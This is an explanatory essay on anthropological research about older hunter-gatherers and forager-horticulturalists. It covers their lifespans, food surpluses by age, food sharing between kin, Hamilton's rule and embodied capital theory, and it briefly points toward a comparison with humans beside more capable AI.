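# Older foragers as food producers and holders of knowledge, and whether humans could keep similar value to far more capable AI

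## What is being claimed about older foragers?

Foragers are people who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Anthropologists who recorded what foragers bring in and eat found that many men and women in their fifties and sixties still produce more food than they consume, and that younger people use older people's skills and knowledge. The further claim that foragers support their old people because the old still contribute enough in return needs separate evidence, and it is the hardest part to test.

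Biologists became interested in old foragers because the standard theory of ageing predicts that there should be few of them. In 1966 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out how strongly natural selection acts against harmful mutations at each age. Lee and Boe (2024), in *Sociality, Food Sharing, and the Evolution of Life Histories*, explain that if a mutation raises the risk of death at 11, its carriers often die before they have any children, so selection removes it. If it raises the risk at 35, selection against it is weaker, because a woman has had most of her children by then. If it raises the risk at 50, it doesn't change how many children she has, so on Hamilton's theory selection does not remove it. Such mutations should accumulate over the generations, and death rates should rise sharply after menopause. Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, call this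 stretch of life the "selection shadow".

Blurton Jones (2016), in *Grandmothers as helpers*, reports that human death rates keep rising gradually after menopause and that forager women live on average 23 years after their last birth. Most explanations since Hamilton's start from the help that older people give their descendants. Gurven and Kaplan (2006), in *Determinants of Time Allocation across the Lifespan*, compare two of these explanations. The grandmother hypothesis holds that long life evolved because older women's help increased the number of surviving grandchildren. Embodied capital theory holds that it evolved because foraging skill takes decades to build and its benefits come late. Davison and Gurven have since extended Hamilton's calculation to count food and information passed to others as well as births.

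### Who the evidence comes from

Most of the measurements come from a handful of peoples.

- The Hadza live in the eastern rift valley of Tanzania, and most of them still relied on wild foods when Blurton Jones and others studied them from the mid-1980s.
- The Ache of Paraguay lived as full-time hunter-gatherers in tropical forest until the 1970s, when epidemics killed about 40 percent of them within a decade of contact; the survivors settled on reservations and took up gardening alongside foraging.
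- The Hiwi live on the savannas of Venezuela, and in the late 1980s they took almost their whole diet from the wild, about two-thirds of it (in calories) as meat.
- The !Kung, whom many authors call the Ju/'hoansi, live in the Kalahari desert of Botswana and Namibia, where the demographer Nancy Howell began recording their births and deaths in the 1960s.
- The Agta forage in the mountains and along the coast of Luzon in the Philippines, and have traded with neighbouring farmers for centuries.
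- The Mbendjele BaYaka are forest foragers of the Congo Basin.
- The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia fish, hunt and gather, and also grow crops in small gardens.

The Tsimane are therefore forager-horticulturalists, as are the Machiguenga and Piro of Peru and the Yanomamo of Venezuela and Brazil. Davison and Gurven point out that many garden tasks take less strength and agility than hunting, so gardeners may keep producing a surplus to later ages than hunter-gatherers can. Because some of the most detailed records of who feeds whom come from the Tsimane, the evidence may overstate how much older hunter-gatherers produce.

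### How long foragers live

The best-known figures come from *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), for which Gurven and Kaplan collected every life table they judged sound for small societies with little or no modern medicine. Life expectancy at birth in their five hunter-gatherer peoples (the Hadza, Ache, Hiwi, !Kung and Agta) ranged from 21 to 37 years. This is the mean age at death of everyone born, including infants, though people often read it as the age at which a typical adult died. If the mean is 35, for example, one death in infancy offsets one death at 70.

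On average, about 57 of every 100 newborns reach age 15, and about 64 percent of those, or 36, reach 45. People who reach 45 can expect to live about 21 more years, to roughly 66. So even where life expectancy at birth is in the low thirties, about a third of children can reach 45, and Gurven and Kaplan estimate that at least a quarter of the population is likely to live as grandparents for 15 to 20 years. Adults die at a low and fairly steady rate of about 1 percent a year until around 40, after which the rate doubles every six to nine years.

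Gurven and Kaplan also put the most common age of adult death at about 72, with a range of 68 to 78 across peoples. This figure has become the usual shorthand for the natural human lifespan, but it is the mode, or peak, of a broad and rather flat distribution, and most adults died before reaching it. The share of adult deaths at or after the peak age was only 18 percent among the Hiwi, about 24 percent among the Hadza and the forest-living Ache, and 35 percent among the !Kung of the 1960s and 1970s. The published table also has identical entries in every column for the Tsimane and the settled Ache, and again for the !Kung and a sample of Australian Aborigines. This looks like a copying error, so the figures for those four groups deserve little weight. The general result doesn't depend on them, because the modes for the Hadza, the Hiwi and the forest Ache (76, 68 and 71) average about 72 on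 their own.

Comparisons with Sweden in the 1750s and with chimpanzees support this result. Sweden had a different climate, diet and economy from the foragers but almost the same life expectancy, with 34 years at birth and about 20 more at age 45. By contrast, only 3 percent of wild chimpanzees reach 45. In captivity, with regular food and veterinary care, 20 percent do, but they can then expect only about seven more years. Better conditions therefore help young chimpanzees much more than old ones, which suggests that slow ageing is a trait of the human species rather than a result of modern living.

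Gurven and Kaplan had the impression, which they label as anecdotal, that many people stay vigorous workers through their sixties, but that few can do significant work in their seventies and people rarely reach 80.

### What living foragers can show about the past

Claims about evolution need evidence about people who lived tens of thousands of years ago. Nobody has direct observations of them, so Gurven and Kaplan use recent hunter-gatherers instead and acknowledge the limits of doing so. Ethnographers have described hundreds of hunter-gatherer cultures, but researchers have studied only about 50, and only five with proper demographic methods. All of them have had contact with traders, farmers, missionaries or soldiers, and they occupy a small part of the range of environments that foragers once lived in. Few had written birth records, so the researchers estimated ages by asking people to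 rank one another from oldest to youngest and tying the ranking to a few known dates. This method is least exact for older people. For the Agta, the age data are too coarse to trust after about 45 or 50.

Population growth raises a separate difficulty. The average forager population in the comparison was growing by about 1 percent a year, which would multiply it some 20,000 times in a thousand years, so conditions like these can't have lasted for long in the past. Perhaps more people died young, or women had closer to four children than the observed average of 5.7. Or perhaps populations grew in most decades, much as they do now, and occasionally crashed. If crashes kept numbers down, an ordinary camp in an ordinary year could have had as many grandparents as a modern one, though there would have been fewer if the cause was steady violence.

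The Hiwi are the main reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007) found comparatively high death rates, with many people killed by others. They suggested that this pattern may represent the Paleolithic better than the lower, disease-driven death rates in the best-known studies. In Gurven and Kaplan's sample, Hiwi adults could expect to live over five years less than adults of the same age in the other groups.

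Gurven and Kaplan give good reasons to doubt life tables built from prehistoric skeletons, in which only 2 to 9 percent of people reach 50 and those aged 45 have 3 to 7 years left to live. These tables imply a death rate at 45 more than seven times that of living foragers, and higher than that of captive chimpanzees, even though prehistoric people's genes can't have been very different from those of living foragers. Error is the likelier explanation, because the bones of old people survive less well and their age is hard to read. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, specialists often record anyone past middle age simply as "40+" or "50+", which lowers the average age at death.

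The combined evidence that human bodies could last about seven decades without medicine is strong. It is much less certain how many people in a Paleolithic band lived that long, and some critics of the grandmother hypothesis have argued that there would have been too few grandmothers to matter.

### Production, knowledge and support

Writers often make three different claims about older foragers in one sentence. For example, in *Long Lives Helped Early Humans Thrive*, Gurven (2025) writes that the young relied on "the experience, wisdom, and support of the elders" to get by, and that long life evolved because it helped foragers survive harsh environments. Gurven has spent two decades with the Tsimane and may well be right, but a reader could think that a single body of evidence supports all three claims.

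One claim is that older foragers are net producers, meaning that over a long period they bring in more food energy than they eat. Researchers can test this by weighing and counting food. When Lee and Boe averaged data from the Ache, Piro, Machiguenga and !Kung, they still found a substantial surplus at 65, the oldest age observed.

Another claim is that old people's knowledge benefits others. This is harder to establish, because it requires showing that an old man's extra knowledge improves other people's lives, not just that he can name more plants than his grandson. Davison and Gurven concede that such benefits, like those of childcare and settling quarrels, are difficult to measure in observational studies.

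The claim about support is different because it gives a reason for what other people do. It holds that foragers feed and protect old people *because* old people provide food and knowledge, which implies that support would shrink if those contributions did. Proof that 60-year-olds produce a surplus and teach useful skills would not settle this claim. People might feed their parents out of affection or duty, or because camp rules oblige everyone to share with everyone. Where nearly all old people are useful, each of these motives produces the same behaviour, so observing that useful old people are fed can't show which motive is at work. The informative cases are old people who are useful or have kin, but not both, such as someone who can no longer contribute but has loving children, or a skilled person with no kin in camp.

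In *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015) tracked food among 1,254 Tsimane people in eight communities for an average of 14 months. From their twenties through their fifties, mothers gave their children more food than they received from them. By their seventies, they received more than they gave. Food production alone therefore can't explain who gets fed, since children can continue to support a mother after she stops providing them with a surplus. The support claim could still hold, because a woman of 72 may mind infants or give advice that the researchers didn't count, and her children may be returning help she gave them earlier.

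### Residual value and Hamilton's rule

To test the support claim, one has to specify what "value" means. Residual value is what a person past their prime can still be expected to provide to others, less what it costs to support them. In symbols, for a person now aged *a*:

residual value = sum, over each future year *t*, of *s*(*t*) × [*F*(*t*) + *S*(*t*) − *U*(*t*)]

*s*(*t*) is the chance that the person is alive in year *t*, *F* is the food they bring in, *S* is the value of their services (childcare, toolmaking, information), measured in the same unit as *F*, and *U* is their upkeep, the food and care they need.

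Because residual value is a sum over a person's future, it can be negative even for someone who is a net producer today. A woman of 66 might produce 500 kilocalories a day more than she eats for five more years, then need 1,500 a day from others for three years before she dies. Her surplus would total about 0.9 million kilocalories, and she would later need about 1.6 million from others. Counted in food alone, her camp would be better off without her. Her services might outweigh that deficit, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can measure them. The definition doesn't depend on age, so it also fits humans living beside far more capable AI systems.

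The nearest published measure is Davison and Gurven's "productive value", the expected effect of a person's future food transfers on the survival and fertility of the group that shares with them. In a UC Santa Barbara account of that work, Gurven described elders as valuable "only up to a point", and put that point at about the mid-seventies.

Evolutionary theory adds a condition on who should help whom. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping a relative when

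*br* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the one who receives help, *c* is the cost to the one who gives it, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. It is 0.5 between parent and child and 0.25 between grandparent and grandchild. Both *b* and *c* count offspring.

Suppose a grandfather feeds a grandchild through a lean season. The food raises the number of children the grandchild can expect to have in a lifetime by 0.4, mostly by improving the odds of growing up. It lowers the number of further children the grandfather can expect to have by 0.05. Then *br* is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which exceeds 0.05, so selection favours the gift. It would not if the grandfather's expected number fell by 0.15. A woman past menopause has no further births to lose, so what counts against the gift is what the food could have done for someone else. If she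 has a dependent child of her own (*r* = 0.5) whose expected offspring the same food would raise by 0.3, *br* for feeding that child is 0.15, more than the 0.1 for feeding the grandchild.

Hooper and colleagues point out that *b* and *c* also change with age. A hungry ten-year-old gains a lot from a meal, and a skilled adult with a surplus loses little by giving it away, so the rule predicts that food will flow steadily from older to younger kin. It also predicts limits to that flow. Gurven and Kaplan found that among the Tsimane, the number of children and grandchildren under 15 whom a woman could help drops considerably after about age 65, which reduces the evolutionary benefit of her staying alive.

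Hamilton's rule can also be applied to a grown grandchild feeding a grandmother of 75. Relatedness is still 0.25, but she will have no more children, so feeding her can spread the family's genes only through the help she will still give to kin. Once that help has ended, the rule gives no direct reason to feed her. But selection acts on broad dispositions rather than single meals, and a general attachment to parents and grandparents could easily persist after it stops being useful. Ethnographic evidence is needed to tell whether it does among foragers.

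## How much food do older foragers produce and eat?

The food a person brings in and the food they eat are the easiest terms in residual value to measure. Researchers record what each person hunts, gathers, catches or harvests over many days, convert it to kilocalories (kcal), and subtract an estimate of what that person eats. They then average the results for people of about the same age. If the average for people in their sixties is above zero, that age group produces a surplus, though some of its members may not.

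### How researchers measure food by age

For *The structure of energy production and redistribution among Tsimane' forager-horticulturalists*, Hooper (2011) measured how much food people produced and ate in eleven Tsimane villages. About twice a week, a Tsimane research assistant asked each family what every member had hunted, caught or harvested in the previous two days, and who had eaten it. The interviews covered an average of 93 days per person. Hooper then estimated the weight of each animal, fish and bunch of plantains and looked up its energy content in nutrition tables.

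He credited game to whoever found and killed it. Crops were harder to credit because one person may clear a field, another plant it and another harvest it. Harvesting takes about 35 percent of the hours people spend on their fields, so he gave the harvester 35 percent of the credit and divided the rest among those who had prepared and tended the field. Women harvested about 1,400 kcal a day of manioc, plantain and other crops apart from rice, while men harvested about 400. After dividing the credit this way, he credited men and women with similar amounts of these crops.

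Hooper estimated how much each person ate from their energy needs, based on age, sex and weight, rather than measuring it. He then scaled the estimates so that total consumption in each region equalled total production. The average for adults was about 2,560 kcal a day. Because of the scaling, surpluses and deficits add up to zero, so the results show who produces more than their share of the food, but not whether there was enough of it. If the interviews missed a tenth of everyone's food, every surplus and deficit would be a tenth too small, but the age at which people switch from one to the other would stay the same.

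Errors that affect some people more than others don't cancel out. People forget or give themselves too much credit. For example, field owners greatly understated how much of the rice harvest their wives and children did, so Hooper multiplied these relatives' harvest days by 2.6 where he had to rely on the owners' yearly reports. Luck also matters, especially in hunting. Davison and Gurven report that Ache hunters come home with nothing from 40 percent of hunts, Hiwi hunters from 65 percent, and Hadza hunters of big game from 96 percent, so a few weeks of records could easily miss a good Hadza hunter's only kill.

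Many studies also count only the food that reaches camp. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, lists this and studies that cover only part of the year among the reasons why estimates of hunter-gatherer production by age are uncertain. Leaving out food eaten outside camp probably matters most for children. When researchers followed Hadza children on foraging trips, the children often collected more food in a day than an adult needs. Children elsewhere may also feed themselves better than the usual figures suggest, and so need less of their elders' surplus.

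For older people, a bigger problem is that food counts leave out much of their work. Gurven and Kaplan found that Machiguenga and Piro people shift late in life towards making and repairing things and processing food. None of this counts as food production, and neither does childcare.

There are also very few old people to measure. Hooper's sample of 1,245 people is one of the larger data sets of its kind, but it includes only 24 people aged 70 or older. Fourteen men and five women were in their seventies, and one man and four women were 80 or older.

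### The surplus at each age

Lee and Boe's average for the Ache, Piro, Machiguenga and !Kung combines men and women. On this average, people first produce as much food as they eat at about age 20, their production peaks at about 50, and they still produce a surplus at 65. These groups have plenty of use for the surplus, because raising a child to 20 takes about ten years of an average person's food, even after subtracting what the child produces.

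The !Kung make up half of this average, and the three South American peoples the other half. If those three count equally within their half, about a third of the average comes from the Machiguenga and Piro, who grow some of their own food. The surplus at 65 is therefore not purely a hunter-gatherer result. The surplus could also end earlier in one of the four peoples than it does in the average.

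Among the Tsimane, Hooper found that men begin to produce more than they eat at about 17 or 18, and women at about 22 or 23. Men's surplus peaks at around 4,000 kcal a day in their late forties, enough to feed one or two other adults, and women's peaks at around 2,000 in their early forties. Gardens are a large part of the reason for these surpluses. According to Davison and Gurven, horticulturalists get 2,162 kcal from an hour of work, while hunter-gatherers get 729. At those rates, producing the 2,500 kcal a person might need in a day takes a little over an hour of gardening or almost three and a half hours of foraging. Gardens matter even more in old age, because Tsimane men in their seventies bring in almost nothing from hunting and get most of what they still produce from their fields.

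How much a surplus per person matters to the group depends on how many people live to produce it, so Hooper multiplied production at each age by the chance of surviving to that age, using Tsimane death rates from before they had much access to modern medicine. By this estimate, men in their fifties produce about 11 percent of all the food the Tsimane grow or catch for themselves, and women in their fifties about 6 percent. Men and women in their sixties produce about 5 percent each. Together, people in their fifties and sixties produce more than a quarter of the total. People in their seventies add only about 3 percent, partly because there are so few of them.

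Davison and Gurven made a similar calculation for hunter-gatherers, using only women's production, and compared the results with those for chimpanzees. At age 50, hunter-gatherers still have 24 percent of their expected lifetime production ahead of them, compared with 2 percent for chimpanzees.

### Who gives food to whom

Someone who produces a surplus could be feeding grandchildren, neighbours or a spouse. Hooper and colleagues used the Tsimane interviews to estimate who received the food. For each pair of relatives, they subtracted what the older person received from what the older person gave. The table shows the results in kilocalories a day, totalled across all of a person's children or grandchildren living in the same community and averaged over givers of all adult ages.

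| Giver | Recipients | Average net gift | Highest net gift | In the giver's seventies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers | Children | 1,107 | 1,737, in their thirties | Not clearly different from zero |
| Mothers | Children | 177 | 1,042, in their thirties | Mothers receive more than they give |
| Grandfathers | Grandchildren | 223 | 337, in their sixties | Grandfathers still give more |
| Grandmothers | Grandchildren | 117 | 176, in their forties | Not clearly different from zero |

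The average for mothers is low partly because it combines decades of giving food with later decades of receiving it, and because it excludes breast milk. The shift from giving to receiving seems to begin in their sixties, but it is statistically clear only in their seventies. Mothers in their late sixties and seventies received about 474 kcal a day from their adult children while passing about 50 kcal a day to their grandchildren.

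Grandparents gave more where the need was greater. Children under 12 received an extra 90 kcal a day from their grandparents if their mother was dead or lived elsewhere, and an extra 60 kcal if their father was dead or lived elsewhere. Children under 12 with both parents present still received 164 kcal a day, so grandparents weren't only replacing missing parents.

Hooper and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared whole households. Among close relatives, households with more food to spare gave to those with more mouths to feed. The older household usually gave to the younger one, but food tended to go the other way if the older household still had many dependent children. Among unrelated households, long-term need had little effect on who gave to whom. This fits Hamilton's rule, which predicts that a relative's need matters more the closer the relationship.

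However, the results for the oldest women are hard to reconcile. Judging by Hooper's production figures, women in their seventies still produce more than they eat. If so, they must give away more food than they receive. Yet Hooper and colleagues found that these women received several hundred kilocalories a day from their children. They also found that wives tended to receive food from their husbands, and older women from their sons- and daughters-in-law. Both results could be right only if old women gave a lot of food to someone else.

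More likely, one of the estimates is wrong. The production figures for women in their seventies come from only five women. The estimates of giving are also partly indirect, because the interviews recorded recipients for only about 16 percent of the garden produce, and Hooper had to assume that people shared the rest in the same way. We can't tell from this evidence whether a typical Tsimane woman of 75 is a net producer.

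### Differences between men and women

According to a widely used estimate, men in ten hunter-gatherer societies produced 68 percent of all calories and 97 percent of the surplus, meaning the food left for others after each producer has eaten. *Reproduction and production in a social context* attributes this estimate to an analysis by Kaplan and colleagues.

A man who produces 68 percent of the food can supply 97 percent of the surplus if the woman who produces the rest needs most of her share herself. Suppose they produce 6,500 kcal a day together, 4,420 from him and 2,080 from her. Hagen puts the daily energy needs of hunter-gatherer adults at about 2,581 kcal for men and 2,019 for women. After eating, he has 1,839 kcal left and she has 61, so he supplies 97 percent of what remains.

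The example also shows that a small measurement error can change the 97 percent figure considerably. If researchers missed 300 kcal a day that each partner ate while out foraging, the error would be less than a tenth of what the couple produces. Correcting it would multiply her surplus by six, to 361 kcal, raise his to 2,139, and lower his share to 86 percent.

An average across ten societies also hides large differences between them. In a comparison of ten hunter-gatherer populations that Hagen draws on, women's production ranged from 40 to 160 percent of what an average adult needs from one population to another, and men's from 100 to 240 percent. Davison and Gurven report that production by age is similar for !Kung men and women, but that older men have much larger surpluses than older women among the Ache, Hiwi and Tsimane.

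The average also combines women of different ages. According to Hagen, in the data behind embodied capital theory, women of childbearing age produced about as much as they ate, and women past menopause produced a modest surplus. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* similarly reports that Ache and Hiwi grandmothers produced quite a small surplus compared with men. It also describes the production figures for both Hadza grandmothers and Hadza men as implausibly high. The figures for grandmothers are important to the grandmother hypothesis.

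Researchers also dispute whether food is the right thing to count. Hooper and colleagues agree that food processing and childcare should be measured, but argue against valuing them by hours alone. They compare a surgeon who transplants a heart with the babysitter who looks after her children meanwhile. The babysitter may have worked just as long, but the surgeon also spent years learning her job, so the two don't deserve equal credit for the transplant. This is a good argument against counting hours. But counting only food gives the babysitter no credit, which is also wrong if the surgeon couldn't have gone to work without her. The 97 percent figure therefore shows who supplies extra food, but it is a much weaker guide to how much families depend on men and women overall.

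### When the surplus ends

Lee and Boe cite the Tsimane as evidence that people can still be net producers at 80. Davison and Gurven report that food production declines steeply for hunter-gatherers in their sixties and for horticulturalists in their seventies, but these claims can be reconciled.

A Tsimane man whose surplus falls from 4,000 kcal a day to 500 still produces more than he eats. Hooper found that the average man's surplus doesn't reach zero until his late seventies. Because the Tsimane also garden, their surplus may last longer than a hunter-gatherer's.

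The figure for age 80 is based on very few people. Three of the four women over 80 in Hooper's sample produced a surplus. If one more of them had been ill that year, the result could have been quite different.

Even with more people, an average can hide a lot of dependence. Suppose half of a group of 75-year-olds each produce 2,000 kcal a day more than they eat, and the other half each need 1,500 kcal a day from others. The group has an average surplus of 250 kcal a day per person, even though half its members rely on others for most of their food.

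Davison and Gurven also note that the declines occur near the most common age of adult death. Most adults die before that age, so they don't reach the point where the average surplus for their age disappears. In this sense, foragers can be said to produce a surplus until near the end of life.

But these studies can't show how long people typically need support before they die, which we need to know for the upkeep term in residual value. They compare people of different ages over a year or so, and don't follow each person to their death. Someone who falls ill at 62 and dies at 63 contributes only a few months of low production to the data, and those who reach 75 are probably healthier than average. We therefore can't conclude from these studies that most people work productively until shortly before they die.

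On average, hunter-gatherers probably produce a surplus of food into their sixties, and forager-horticulturalists into their seventies. The surplus could easily end several years earlier or later than this, because researchers have measured so few people over 70.

### A young family and an older couple

An older couple's surplus is most useful to families with several young children. Lee and Boe describe a calculation by the Russian economist Alexander Chayanov for a couple who marry at 20 and have a child every two years. After 14 years, the number of consumers for each producer has doubled. Ukrainian peasants in the early twentieth century responded by working longer hours, but hunter-gatherers in harsher conditions would have been less able to do so.

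Hooper found that the average Tsimane household with parents in their early thirties eats about 3,000 kcal a day more than it produces. Households break even when the parents are about 40, and those with parents in their fifties produce a surplus of about 3,000 kcal a day. The following figures for individuals are invented, but they fit those averages.

- A father of 33 produces 1,600 kcal a day more than he eats, and a mother of 30 produces 700 more. They have four children, aged 10, 7, 4 and 1, who need 1,400, 1,500, 1,400 and 1,000 kcal more than they produce. The parents' surplus is 2,300 and the children's deficit is 5,300, so the family is short by 3,000.
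- The mother's parents are 56 and 54. He produces 2,700 kcal a day more than he eats, and she produces 1,500 more. They still have a daughter of 13 at home, who needs 1,200 more than she produces. That leaves them with a surplus of 3,000.

The older couple could in theory cover the young family's whole deficit, but they probably have other grown children to help, and the measured gifts are much smaller. If each of the four children received the 164 kcal a day that Hooper and colleagues found for children under 12 with both parents present, their grandparents would supply 656 kcal a day, just over a fifth of what the family needs. Grandparents also give food to their grown children, but on average a parent's household gave each grown child's household only about 150 kcal a day, net. The rest has to come from other people, such as the couple's brothers and sisters. Lee and Boe note that hunter-gatherers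 typically share food within groups of three to five households, which spreads the burden further.

Young families run a food deficit even when children produce much of what they eat. Hagen simulated hunter-gatherer families under a wide range of assumptions about how quickly children learn to forage and how much adults produce. With a birth every three years until the mother was 38, children produced on average about two-thirds of what they ate, but the average family didn't start to produce a surplus until the mother was 45. At the levels of adult production found in eight of the ten hunter-gatherer populations, every simulated family spent at least some years in deficit.

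Who makes up the shortfall in food can differ from one people to another. Hooper and colleagues point out that Ache data suggest the opposite of the Tsimane pattern. Young Ache families appear to produce a surplus, while families with parents in their forties and fifties appear to run a deficit. They suggest this may be because Ache women have fewer children early in life, because older Ache produce less than older Tsimane, or both. If the main reason is the timing of births, an Ache man of 50 could still produce far more than he eats, but his children would need more than that surplus. His household would depend on food from others, perhaps including young couples and the unmarried men whom Lee and Boe list among those who help mothers.

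## Why does output hold up as strength declines?

Tsimane men's food surplus peaks in their late forties, long after men are at their strongest. In *Modeling Growth and Senescence in Physical Performance Among the Ache*, Walker and Hill tested most Ache people over age 10 and found that physical performance tends to peak in the early twenties. The best-known explanation for the gap is that skill makes up for lost strength. Older people also change the work they do, and they can grow a lot of food in gardens without being especially strong.

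### Embodied capital theory

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, proposed embodied capital theory to explain why humans have long childhoods, large brains and long lives. Embodied capital is the strength, skill and knowledge in a person's body and brain that raise what they can produce later. The argument has five steps:

1. Humans live on rich foods that are hard to get. Chimpanzees spend about 95 percent of their feeding time on food they can simply pick. In ten forager societies, such food supplied only about 8 percent of calories. People extracted another 32 percent from the ground, shells or tree trunks, and hunted the remaining 60 percent.
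2. Getting these foods takes skill as well as strength, and skill takes years to learn.
3. Children produce little while they learn, so older people feed them. By age 15, Ache, Hiwi and Hadza children had eaten over 25 percent of the food they could expect to eat in their lives, but had produced less than 5 percent of what they could expect to produce.
4. Adults repay this cost by producing more than they eat. They have more time to repay it if they live longer, so selection favours traits that keep adults alive.
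5. A longer life makes a longer period of learning worthwhile, so the two evolve together.

Kaplan and colleagues also suggest a more direct link between diet and long life. Large animals provide more meat than one family can eat at once, which encourages sharing. People who are sick or injured can then eat while they recover, so fewer of them die.

To check whether selection would link learning and survival in this way, Kaplan and colleagues built a mathematical model. An animal grows and learns for *t* years and then starts to reproduce. It spends a share *λ* of its energy on staying alive. Selection favours the values of *t* and *λ* that maximise the energy it can put into reproduction over its life:

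*W* = *e*^(−*μt*) × (1 − *λ*) × *P* ÷ (*μ* − *g*)

*μ* is the yearly death rate, which falls as *λ* rises, and *e*^(−*μt*) is the chance that an animal that survives infancy reaches adulthood. *P* is its yearly production when it becomes an adult, and *g* is the yearly rate at which further learning raises that production. The model assumes *μ* is larger than *g*.

Staying alive is worth more to an animal that is still getting better at its work. Suppose 2 percent of adults die each year and adults learn nothing more. Their expected production over the rest of their lives is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 times what they produce in their first adult year. Reducing the death rate to 1.5 percent raises this to 67 times, an increase of a third. But if learning adds 1 percent a year to production, the same reduction doubles expected production, from 100 to 200 times the first year's.

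In the model, delaying reproduction for another year of growth and learning is worthwhile if that year raises adult production by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of death. At the safest ages, this risk is about 1 percent for foragers and 3.5 percent for chimpanzees. A year that adds 2 percent to adult production would therefore be worthwhile for a young forager but not for a young chimpanzee.

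However, adults in this model never grow weak. Their death rate stays the same and their production keeps rising until they die. The model can explain why a long learning period and a long life would evolve together, but not how much a person should be able to produce at 60.

### Do harder foods take longer to master?

If the theory is right, people should reach their best hourly returns later for foods that take more skill. Kaplan and colleagues report these ages for the Ache and Hiwi:

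| Food | Ache | Hiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | About 20 | About 25 |
| Honey | No figure | About 25 (men) |
| Palm hearts and starch | Early twenties (women) | No figure |
| Roots | No figure | 35 to 45 (women) |
| Game | Mid-thirties (men) | 30 to 35 (men) |

The order roughly fits the theory. Fruit collecting among the Hiwi is a partial exception, but it often means walking through the night to a distant grove and carrying a heavy load back 10 to 20 kilometres.

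Hadza women fit the theory less well, because they seem to reach their best rate of digging roots by early adulthood. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the women get enough practice as children that they need only adult strength to reach this rate. This may be true, but the theory can then explain a late peak by long learning and an early peak by early practice, so the age of the peak can't be used to test it without separate measurements of practice and strength.

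### Strength and skill among Ache and Tsimane hunters

*Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of Eastern Paraguay* (Walker, Hill and colleagues, 2002) combined records of hunting trips from the early 1980s, the late 1990s and 2000 with measurements of the hunters' bodies to try to separate strength from skill. Ache men were strongest at about 24, but brought in the most meat per hour at about 37 in the earlier records and 42 in the later ones. Between the ages of 24 and 40, the average return rose from 0.3 to 0.7 kilograms of raw meat an hour.

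Walker and colleagues also measured finding animals separately from killing them. Men found the most prey per hour in their late thirties, but they found the most monkeys per hour at age 49. Their chance of killing a monkey they had found peaked at about 45. Monkey hunters have to predict where the animals will flee and find a clear shot through the undergrowth without hitting one another. For prey in general, bigger men were no more likely to make a kill than smaller men of the same age.

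The Ache way of life had changed greatly between the two sets of records. A man of 20 in the late 1990s had grown up on a reservation with school, farming and paid work, while a man of 45 had grown up hunting in the forest. Some of the difference must come from their upbringing. But the records from the early 1980s, soon after the Ache settled, already showed a peak at age 37. Researchers also recorded eight men first in their late teens or early twenties and again in their thirties or forties. All eight had improved, two of them only slightly.

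Walker and colleagues also paid 11 inexperienced men, aged 14 to 37, to hunt and keep notes. After an average of 54 days of hunting each over about 13 months, the men had not detectably improved, which Walker and colleagues consider consistent with hunting taking decades to master. This is weak evidence, though, because luck varies so much from day to day that the study could have missed improvement ten times faster than is usual for Ache hunters.

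The Tsimane provide a better test in one respect, because schooling could not have kept the younger men from learning to hunt. In *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?* (2006), Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez studied 59 hunters, none of whom had gone to school. They also measured strength directly instead of relying on body size. They used the results to compare embodied capital theory with a version of the grandmother hypothesis in which small body size is the main thing that delays adulthood, and children learn adult skills quickly once they are big enough.

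Both accounts were partly right. Physical size was the main limit on noticing tracks, sounds and smells, and on hitting a stationary target. But men could take 10 to 20 years after reaching adult size to become fully proficient at encountering and killing important prey.

### Hunting skill at 40 sites

The largest study of hunting skill found an earlier peak. Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. None of these societies lived entirely by foraging. Skill can't be observed directly, so they estimated it from the size of the harvest:

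harvest = *S*^*η* × *L*^*β* × *α*

*S* is the hunter's skill and *L* is the time spent hunting, while *α* covers dogs, guns, helpers and similar factors. The exponents *η* and *β* determine how strongly skill and time affect the harvest. For a hunter of age *x*, the model assumes that

*S*(*x*) = *e*^(−*mx*) × (1 − *e*^(−*kx*))^*b*

Abilities grow at rate *k* and decline at rate *m*, and *b* determines how much the growing part matters.

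The average hunter's skill peaked at 33. It was 89 percent of its maximum at 18 and fell below that level only after 56. An 80-year-old might still have two-thirds of the maximum. Fitting the same type of curve to these figures gives about 93 percent at 50, 85 percent at 60 and 77 percent at 70.

Hunters varied widely around these averages. The average age of peak skill ranged from 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. The Ache supplied much of the early evidence for late peaks, but they are unusual, since only two other sites had a peak as late as theirs, at 37. Some men also had only half the adult skill of others in their community. Within a site, hunters differed more in how fast their skill declined than in how fast it grew, so one man of 60 might still hunt nearly as well as ever while another in the same camp has become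 much worse.

The estimates for old age need particular caution. Where a site had no records from old hunters, the curve at those ages depends on the equation and on data from other sites. The records also cover only people who still hunt. If men tend to stop when their eyesight or knees fail, those who continue will make the average 70-year-old look more capable than he is.

A modest loss of skill can also mean a larger loss of food. If *η* is 2, a hunter who keeps 85 percent of his skill brings home 0.85², or about 72 percent, of his former harvest from a hunt of the same length. He brings home even less if he tires and returns early.

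The main difficulty in separating strength from skill is that *S* combines everything about a hunter that changes with age, including stamina, eyesight and knowledge. Koster and colleagues note that the average peak comes near the age at which physical strength and ecological knowledge both level off. Their results show that hunting ability falls slowly on average, but they don't show that knowledge compensates for weakness. The Ache and Tsimane studies are better evidence that it does, though they cover only two peoples.

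### Evidence from children and from Pemba

Data on children also test the theory that foraging takes a long time to learn, since children who already forage well would count against it. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) compiled published data on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. On average, 10-year-olds brought in about half as much as 20-year-olds. Returns from fruit and shellfish rose quickly and reached adult levels by adolescence, while returns from tubers and game were still rising at 20.

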